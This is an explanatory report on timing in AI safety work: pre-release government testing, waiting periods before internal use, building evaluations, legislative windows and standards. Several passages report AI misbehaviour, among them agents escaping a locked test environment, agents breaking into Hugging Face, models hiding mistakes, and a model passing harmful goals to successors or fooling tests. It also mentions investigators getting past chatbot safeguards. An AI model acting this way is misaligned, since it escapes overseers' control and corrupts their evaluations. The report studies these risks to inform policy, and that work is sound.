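The American government now tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework for this. Under the order, companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". This applies to models that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates as "covered", based on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order does not authorise requiring companies to get permission before a release.

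The period therefore lasts at most 30 days and can end well before the public gets the model. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A three-week test can be finished in 30 days but not in 14.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but was still keeping it confidential in September. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or reveal who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside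 expert can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in independent research centres and accepts that this would take extra time.

Secrecy also makes it harder for an outside team to judge whether its work is replaceable. The government may already have good tests of whether a model can break into networks. The company may know about them, because the order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers. The team should therefore ask the company before spending five months building its own tests.

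A separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Before the June order, it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but that count doesn't show how many finished before a release or changed a release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which help testers see what the underlying model can do.

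CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent director, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Its staff may still be testing models in private, but other evaluators can't build on unpublished results.

In September, the US government also reportedly tried to control who tested new models first. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House asked both companies not to share these models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had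 confirmed the request to Kelly by 25 September. If the report is right, British testers, who usually see models before release, were still waiting for these after the public had them.

Testing in sequence can remove much of the benefit of a second agency. Suppose two agencies each have a 70 per cent chance of producing a usable result if they get the full testing period, and their delays are independent. If they start together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 per cent. If the second agency gets only the last few days and its chance drops to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 76 per cent.

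### Why public release can be too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can cause harm as soon as it exists. Employees might misuse it, it might act against its developers' wishes, or someone might steal its weights. METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, but wants companies to look for dangerous abilities earlier and forecast them before training. Some serious incidents in 2026 happened during training or testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes one in which AI agents escaped from a locked testing environment.

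The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, puts the important deadline before release, on the day a company first lets a model do its AI research. If that model has harmful goals, it could pass them on to a more capable successor. By the time the company considers releasing the successor, the new model may be able to fool the tests, or competition may make the company unwilling to hold it back.

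The group also thinks that delaying only the public release can do harm, because the company's internal models move further ahead of the public ones and governments and outside researchers find out later what AI can do. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September 2026, and found that the internal ones were more capable on average. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow. A public release needs filters, legal checks and extra training for everyday uses, most of which a company doesn't need for its own research with the model.

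There are also good arguments for delaying release. Criminals can't use a model without access to it, and the AI Futures Project accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. Its biggest worry about early release is that rival companies could use the model to speed up their own research. It still leans towards public release for current models, but calls this recommendation tentative.

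The right deadline for the team in the example depends on the harm it wants to prevent. If the team is worried about criminals using the model to break into networks, it has until the public release. If it is worried about the model doing so by itself, its tests must be ready before employees give the model access to the company's systems.

Suppose employees will start using the model in month 4, the public will get it in month 6, and half the tests' value comes from informing each of these two release decisions. The full version of the tests, ready in month 5, is too late for the first decision, so its impact falls from 60.7 to 30.3. The reduced version described earlier, ready in month 2 and worth 60 per cent as much, is in time for both and has an impact of 39.7. The reduced version is better unless the decision about public release accounts for about two-thirds or more of the value.

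### A fixed wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a law that would give evaluators more time by making companies wait before using a model internally. Companies regularly save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, a company would have to send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the checkpoint's exact weights, and then wait a fixed number of days.

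The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find as models improve. Examples are problems that appear only in long tasks or among large groups of agents. The rule would cover models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency. Companies could keep training during the wait, because annawang thought a ban on training would encourage them to submit fewer checkpoints. A company that trained continuously would therefore be using a version at least 10 days old.

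Anthropic's chief executive made a similar proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for a legally required waiting period before companies use a much more capable model to develop later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, a qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version of the wait.

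If the company had to wait 60 days from month 4, employees would start using the model in about month 6, and the team's full tests would be ready in time for both decisions. The tests' impact would then return to 60.7. A 14-day wait would be too short, because it would end before month 5. Even 60 days may be too short if nobody has started building the tests.

The wait may slow AI progress less than its supporters hope. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only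 slightly worse.

These estimates depend on one model of how AI research speeds up. They also measure the delay to superintelligence, but the time available for each test matters more to an evaluator. Sixty days would be several times as long as most evaluators in the table had, regardless of its effect on the overall pace of research.

Checking that companies obeyed would be difficult. The Tech Trenches post points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its 14-day wait, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work. An auditor with a hash could confirm which version the company had submitted and when, but would need access to the company's records to learn what employees had done with it.

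Patel supports a waiting period in which the public uses a model for at least 90 days before any company can use it to build its successor. He argues that if a company can't control a model well enough to release it, it shouldn't trust the model to build the next one. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release. This version would help teams that have no special access, because they could test the public model for three months before the company used it for research. But it would be riskier if the safeguards against misuse were weak.

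### Building tests before the model exists

An evaluator with a week of access to a model can run existing tests but rarely has time to build new ones. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It expected developing the experiments it needed to take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

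The tests in the example take five months to build, so the team has to start before the company has a new model to test. The team can try early drafts on the company's current model. This will show whether the questions are clear and the software works, but not whether the questions will be hard enough for the new model.

METR has already had this problem. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks were that long. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the test can establish that its time horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

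Longer tasks take time to prepare. If ten skilled people each have to attempt a 40-hour task to show how long it takes, that is 400 hours of work. The test's builders also have to guess how capable the next model will be. Suppose the length of the longest task that models can manage doubles every four months. A test that takes five months to build then has to cover tasks about 2.4 times as long as today's limit, or 38 hours if the limit is now 16. Some of these tasks will seem pointlessly hard when the team writes them, since no existing model can do them.

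The team should therefore prepare everything it can before access begins. It can write the scoring rules, agree with the company on which results would cause concern, and practise the whole procedure on an older model. When the new model arrives, the evaluators can spend the week running tests instead of fixing software.

### When another release follows

Missing one release often does less damage than it seems, because another soon follows. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. In autumn 2026, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 48 days after Opus 5.5. Suppose a company releases a similar model every two months and a safety team finishes its tests a month late. The team misses one of the next six releases, but its tests can still inform the other five. This is a strong reason not to drop important checks to save a month.

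The argument is weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability, because that model may do damage that a later test can't undo. Past intervals also don't reliably predict the next one. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January and may extend the delay. After an incident in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A pause like this delays the deadline, but it doesn't give evaluators more time if their work has to stop too.

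Some kinds of safety work keep more of their value until the next release than others. A general test can stay useful for years if developers don't train their models on its questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for measuring how much a model helps with work that could be harmless or dangerous. Scale AI kept the questions private and ran them on about 30 models. The best models answered about 67 per cent correctly, so the test can still measure improvement.

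DualChem also shows how slow this work can be. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark appeared more than a year and a half later. A team that started a similar project for a particular release would probably miss it, but might finish in time for many later ones.

Findings about one model lose their value much faster. If a company replaces a model after 48 days, an evaluator who starts on launch day and needs three weeks will finish with only 27 days left before the finding no longer applies to the newest version. The finding may stay useful for longer if people keep using the old model. A team that starts again with every release may never catch up, so it helps to have a reusable test that the team can run on each new model.

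In spring 2026, for example, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information that could help with an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the report was ready in October and came out on 18 November. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance. The findings were too old to use in deciding whether a new model was safe, but they gave lawmakers an example of safeguards failing.

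A finding can stay useful for longer if it explains the cause of a fault. The finding that a model hides its mistakes may not be true of the next version, but the finding that rewarding models for finished work teaches them to hide their mistakes would, if correct, help with any model trained that way. A cause usually takes longer to establish, so a team with little time may have to warn the company about the fault first and investigate the cause later.

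### When a second evaluator is insurance

Evaluators working on the same release may do quite different jobs. OpenAI has given four organisations access to its internal systems, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will examine models during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

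This arrangement covers more risks than four copies of one test would, but it provides less backup for each result. None of the others is due to do Goodfire's work if Goodfire is late. Apollo and METR overlap more, because both will examine whether OpenAI can detect bad behaviour. All four depend on OpenAI for access, so a delay in getting it could stop them all at once.

The company's need for a second result also depends on what the first evaluator finds. If one team shows that a model can break into a protected network, a second demonstration adds little, and the second team would do more good by testing a fix. A second team that uses a different method is much more valuable when the first team finds nothing, because a failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one.

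A week of access rarely leaves time to wait for one team's result before choosing what the other should do. Both teams can start with different methods and share any serious finding immediately. If one team shows early that the model is dangerous, the other can spend the remaining days checking whether the company's safeguards prevent the harm.

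## Proposals that must be ready for a legislative window

A legislature may take up a subject once and then leave it alone for years, so people who want a law have to guess when lawmakers will be willing to act and have a proposal ready by then. An evaluator who misses one model release, by contrast, can often be ready for the next a few months later.

### How a window opens

The best-known account of this problem is by the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run mostly separately. The first is the problems officials are paying attention to, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. The second is the proposals specialists discuss and revise for years. The third is politics, which includes elections,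 changes of leadership and the public mood. A new law becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window.

Windows rarely stay open long. The public loses interest, sympathetic officials leave, or lawmakers pass something and feel they have dealt with the problem. A window can also close because nobody has an acceptable proposal. Some windows open on a schedule, for example when a programme comes up for renewal, but others follow events nobody predicted.

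Working out a proposal usually takes longer than a window lasts, so its supporters have to start before they know what will interest lawmakers. Kingdon gives the example of urban public transport, which its supporters offered first as a solution to traffic jams, then to pollution, and later to energy shortages.

American controls on AI chips followed a similar pattern in late 2026. At the end of October, a scandal about a suspected Chinese spy with ties to the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to chip sales to China. Three bills to restrict those sales had already been in preparation for months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to add them to the annual defence bill with few changes. Five weeks would have been very little time to write and negotiate the bills from scratch.

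The supporters of chip controls had also failed a year earlier, when Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so supporters could expect another chance. The new package still had to pass both chambers when Eastland was writing.

### What it means to be ready

A proposal is ready when it has a text that lawmakers can vote on, evidence that it would help, sponsors willing to push for it, and answers to opponents' objections. Each can take months, and a proposal that lacks one can miss the window.

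A law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects had most of this by autumn 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), senior senators from both parties negotiated it throughout the two-year Congress. They published a compromise on 30 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, and spent the break hearing colleagues' concerns and amending the text. The Senate passed the bill on 19 November, the House passed it on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later.

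Both votes took place in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. This was possible because the text was nearly finished before the election. But the bill also had Trump's strong support, which most proposals to regulate AI companies lack, so preparation only partly explains its speed.

A bill can have text and sponsors and still not be ready. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident.

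The bill may not cover the incident that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A small group could compare the bill's definitions with what happened and send the sponsors a correction. Others would probably notice the gap eventually, but a correction is much easier to make before the committee votes.

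Sponsors matter as much as wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions. Representatives who ask what they should do, like those Soares met in Washington, could get an answer from caucus members who have already studied the drafts. An outside group with a draft would also know which members to contact.

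Legislation passes through a series of steps. A committee usually holds a hearing and then votes, the whole chamber votes, the other chamber does the same, and the president signs or vetoes the result. Extra staff can improve a bill at each step, but they can't do much to make the steps happen at the same time.

### Whether a missed measure passes later

How much a missed window matters depends on whether the same measure would pass at the next one. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) provides the best evidence on this. It tracks whether more than 800 US state policies, all put to close referendums since 1900, were in force in later years.

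He included only referendums that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points. A measure that won 50.5 per cent of the vote was about as popular as one that won 49.5 per cent, and luck largely decided which one passed. If the measures that passed are much more likely to be in force decades later, their passing must be the main reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

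Many measures that barely failed did pass within the next few years or decades, but few of the others passed after that. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. Policy persistence is the extent to which passing or failing a measure now decides whether it is in force years later. It is a form of what MacAskill and colleagues call contingency.

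Freitas-Groff estimates that a policy that passes is in force for at least 100 more years on average than if it had failed. Charity evaluators had usually assumed much less. They often treated a successful campaign as bringing a policy forward by about five years, and one analysis of ballot initiatives used four. One commenter replied that evaluators may have chosen a short period on purpose, to allow for other ways a policy's benefits shrink. Freitas-Groff thought such allowances might justify using 50 to 100 years, but not five or ten.

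The comparison also includes the efforts of people who tried again after losing. Using a method that separates out later attempts, Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 percentage points, instead of 40. The method relies on a strong assumption, but a higher estimate makes sense. Winning now makes less difference if a bill's supporters would try again next year than if nobody would take it up.

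#### Why policies last

Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and few people try to repeal what passed or revive what failed. He found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in place, or that policies build their own support. Policies with larger effects lasted about as long, so unimportant measures don't explain the result.

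This explanation suggests that AI laws may be less likely to last than most laws. Freitas-Groff found that policies were somewhat less persistent when people could expect interest in them to grow after the vote, and when they had received more news coverage before it. Interest in AI is still rising, and companies have a lot of money at stake.

Colorado, an early example, passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that relies on notices to consumers. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A study like Freitas-Groff's might still count Colorado's law as having survived, because he asked whether a policy "or a version of it" was in force.

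Close state referendums are also an imperfect guide to Congress. Freitas-Groff's sample of congressional bills, which is much smaller and covers a shorter period, shows a similar pattern. But failed bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, probably because lawmakers, unlike referendum voters, can bargain over the details. Supporters of a bill that fails in Congress may therefore still get part of what they wanted some years later.

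Opponents of regulation can try again too. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Eleven months later, a three-year version of the ban appeared in a House draft.

The largest doubt is whether any AI law passed now will still matter in a century. Suppose AI changes so much that a law passed in 2026 is irrelevant by 2036. Passing a law raises the chance that it is in force by close to 100 percentage points just after the vote, and still by more than 40 points 20 years later. If the increase averages 60 points over the ten years, passing the law adds about six years in force, which is most of the time in which it could do any good. Six years is close to the old five-year assumption, though for a different reason.

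### The federal bills of 2026

The main attempt to pass a federal AI safety law in 2026 began on 4 June, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish safety plans, let independent auditors check every six months that they were following the plans, and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

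In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This overriding of state laws by federal law, called preemption, became the main dispute. The leaders of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

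Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft. A single bill might have gone to eight House committees, any of which could have delayed it. In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

By mid-September, the window for passing a law before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). More than 100 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. He said the House could then combine the pieces into one bill and vote on it in December.

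The elections on 3 November changed what each side could gain by waiting. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so from January they could write a bill with less Republican help. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI systems to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

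On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January. That date was therefore a deadline for the Republicans, but closer to a starting point for the other sponsor.

Five weeks before that date, Trahan had still not published the full text of her revised bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers also disagreed about whether to override state laws. A December vote on the safety rules seemed unlikely, and most of their supporters were looking to the next Congress.

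The new Congress may not act quickly either. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats have neither, and Trump prefers companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects several openings for agreement between the parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In Kingdon's terms, the problem has plenty of attention and plenty of proposals, but the politics have only partly changed.

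#### Whether to hurry for December

Suppose a small group is drafting audit rules in November 2026. It can finish in two weeks if it works quickly, and otherwise in March. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Congress will pass a suitable bill in December and, if not, a 40 per cent chance that it will pass one in 2027. A draft that gets into either law is worth 100, and nobody else will write one.

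A draft that is ready for December can also be used in 2027, so it has a 46 per cent chance of becoming law. A draft that is ready in March has a 36 per cent chance, because it comes too late if Congress passes a bill in December. Hurrying therefore adds 10 percentage points, but the group should take its time if hurrying would make the rules more than about 22 per cent worse. The group can usually revise its draft over the winter if no law passes in December. When it can, it should write a short version first, unless that would delay something more valuable.

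States may provide an earlier opportunity. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without opposition in 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, so a group that prepares material for one could reuse much of it for the other.

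### Whether to accept a weak law early

People who agree that AI needs regulation disagree about how much to ask for while lawmakers are interested. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted Congress to act even if the law was imperfect, and thought waiting too long was now the greater risk.

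This claim does fairly well on the earlier tests for false urgency, since it includes a decision-maker and a deadline. But OpenAI has an interest in the answer, because a law passed quickly would probably be closer to what the companies already do, and a national standard would save them from following different rules in each state. Lehane also wanted the rules to be "carefully targeted".

But OpenAI's Lehane also said that states should keep passing laws until Congress acts, and that a common standard should not freeze requirements. On the same day, he endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. OpenAI's stake in the legislation is a reason to check the details of any bill it backs, but it doesn't show that there was no legislative window.

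Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has argued that earlier efforts tried to do too much in a small legislative window. On this view, supporters of regulation should decide beforehand which few provisions matter most, so that they can drop the rest if time runs short. Obernolte and Trahan's decision to split their draft followed similar logic, though the part about catastrophic risks was one of the parts that stalled.

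Other critics worry that a weak law will keep out a stronger one. Brad Carson, president of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that tying states' hands would be a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In June, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said that three years was "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The head of a technology trade group replied that different state rules would be especially expensive for small companies.

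#### Ceilings and floors

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the federal law is a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. The table gives invented values for the protection that each arrangement provides over three years. In this example, state laws start weaker than the federal law but improve every year.

| Arrangement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
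| State laws only | 30 | 45 | 60 | 135 |
| Federal law as a ceiling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Federal law as a floor | 50 | 50 | 60 | 160 |

The ceiling adds 15 units and the floor adds 25. If supporters can push for only one, they should choose the floor unless its chance of passing is less than 60 per cent of the ceiling's. But if states would have reached 80 in the third year, their laws alone would be worth 155, and the ceiling would do harm. This is the danger Fiefia has in mind, and it is greatest when the technology changes quickly and states respond to it.

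A weak law can also block a stronger federal one, because lawmakers may feel they have finished with the subject. Suppose lawmakers can pass a weak law now that provides 50 units a year for ten years, or wait two years for a chance at a strong law worth 100 a year. Leaving state laws aside, the weak law is worth 500 over the ten years even if it blocks the strong one completely. The strong law would be worth 800 over the remaining eight years, so waiting is better only if it has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of passing, which is a lot to expect with a divided government.

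It isn't clear how often weak laws block stronger ones. Freitas-Groff looked for signs that passing a measure led to later efforts to extend or undo the same policy, and found only slight signs of either. This is mild evidence against both the hope that a weak law leads to a strong one and the fear that it provokes a backlash. We can infer little from it about whether lawmakers are willing to spend more time on a subject after they have passed something.

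The June draft addressed this problem by having both the freeze on state laws and the audit requirements expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would create one of Kingdon's scheduled windows, and researchers could prepare evidence for it from the day the law passed. But if most policies last because people stop paying attention, an expiry date would remove that protection, and the audits would end unless enough lawmakers still cared about them. Supporters would also have to prevent Congress from renewing the freeze without the audits.

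A pause in AI development could make the choice less urgent. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign to stop work on the most advanced models. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that this would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. A later deadline would help anyone who is not ready, but a pause would itself need political support, possibly more than an audit law, so it isn't an easy way to gain time.

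### When a second bill helps

By December 2026, several House members were working on overlapping proposals. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu was drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also set a federal floor. To an outsider, Lieu's bill might look like wasted effort.

Lieu's bill could still be a useful backup if Trahan and Obernolte can't agree, or if the Energy and Commerce Committee doesn't make time for their bill. Lieu was also about to join the House leadership, so he might be able to advance a bill when other sponsors couldn't. The Kill Switch Act was a similar backup in a different committee.

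A second bill, unlike a second set of safety tests, can make the first less likely to succeed. The two compete for cosponsors, staff time and a place on the calendar. Members may put off supporting either until they know which will win, and leaders can cite the disagreement as a reason to wait.

Suppose a bill has a 30 per cent chance of becoming law on its own. If a second bill had the same chance and neither affected the other, the chance that at least one passes would be 51 per cent. If competition lowered each bill's chance to 25 per cent, the combined chance would be 44 per cent, which is still better than a single bill. But if it lowered each to 15 per cent, the combined chance would be 28 per cent, slightly below the original 30. Even these combined figures are probably too high, because they treat the bills as independent, and a veto threat or a crowded calendar could stop both.

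Sponsors can reduce the harm by agreeing on what the bills have in common. A second bill takes away few votes if members who support one will also vote for the other. The bills are also easier to combine if they share definitions. At present, the FRONTIER Act covers developers based on how many calculations they use in training, while the Kill Switch Act uses training costs above $100 million and past earnings from the system. Someone would have to reconcile these tests before combining the bills into one law.

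An outside group can often help most by writing a clause that fits either bill instead of a third complete proposal. Trahan and Lieu both want a federal floor, for example, but a floor needs a way to decide which state laws are "more protective", and the answer is unclear if a state requires more frequent but less thorough audits. The text of Trahan's version was still unpublished in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so there was time to suggest a rule for such cases before the sponsors committed to one.

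## Contributions that must arrive before a standard is settled

Laws on AI often leave the technical details to standards, which are documents that describe an agreed way of doing something. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but the experts writing a standard decide what a good log contains. A group that was too late to influence a law can still affect how the law works in practice if it reaches those experts before they settle the text.

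### How a standard is made

The European standards for the AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which bring together national standards bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes the middle stages of the committee's work. The table adds the stages that usually come before and after.

| Step | What happens | What outsiders can still change |
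|---|---|---|
| Scope | The committee decides what the standard will cover | Whether it covers a risk at all |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | Definitions, requirements and test methods |
| Enquiry | National bodies collect public comments and vote on the draft | Particular clauses, if a comment offers better wording and a reason |
| Comment resolution | The working group accepts or rejects the comments | Little, unless an expert in the group argues for them |
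| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the whole text | Almost nothing |
| Publication and review | Companies use the standard, and the committee later revises it | The next edition |

Suppose a small group wants the logging standard to cover the commands that an AI agent sends to other programs. While the experts are still drafting, the group can propose a clause. At the Enquiry stage, it has to persuade them to reopen a text they may have spent years agreeing on, and a change to one clause may affect several others. At the final vote, countries can only accept or reject the whole standard, and few would reject it over one missing clause.

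Anyone in a member country can comment during the Enquiry, including people who don't belong to their national standards body, but even an excellent comment that took months to prepare may come too late to change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures for the overdue AI standards. If the Enquiry vote is positive and the committee skips the final vote, it will deal with the comments in the next version.

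CEN and CENELEC also asked the committee to give the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. The working groups would see the drafts for final comments before the Enquiry, so an outsider needed a contact in one of them. The consumer organisation ANEC had such a contact for the standard on quality management, because its experts had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. A group that finishes its text on time can therefore still be too late to join the people who will use it.

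Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the technology industry dominates these committees. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is hardly neutral. If it is right, somebody else will certainly write the logging clause, but that person may work for a company that has to follow it, and their version may not be equivalent to the group's.

Outsiders also need to know when the experts are making each decision. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the European Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

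### Why early choices can last

An early choice can last because other people's decisions come to depend on it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1983) describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else will join it. The winning side needn't be the better one, and a small incentive won't persuade individual drivers to switch.

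*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) is about technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. For example, suppose AI companies are choosing between two formats for safety reports, A and B. They choose one at a time, and each is equally likely to prefer either. A company gains 9.5 units from using the format it prefers. It also gains 1 unit for each earlier company that chose the same format, because more auditors can read it.

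Once A leads by 10 companies, even those that prefer B will choose A, so A's lead can only grow. The same is true of B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each choice, like a random walk between two barriers. A's chance of winning is its distance from B's barrier divided by the distance between the barriers, so a lead of 4 gives A a 14/20, or 70 per cent, chance.

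The last column shows what happens if B is worth 2 units more to every company. A then needs a lead of 12 to win, while B needs only 8.

| A's lead | A's chance of winning if the formats are equally good | A's chance of winning if B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% |

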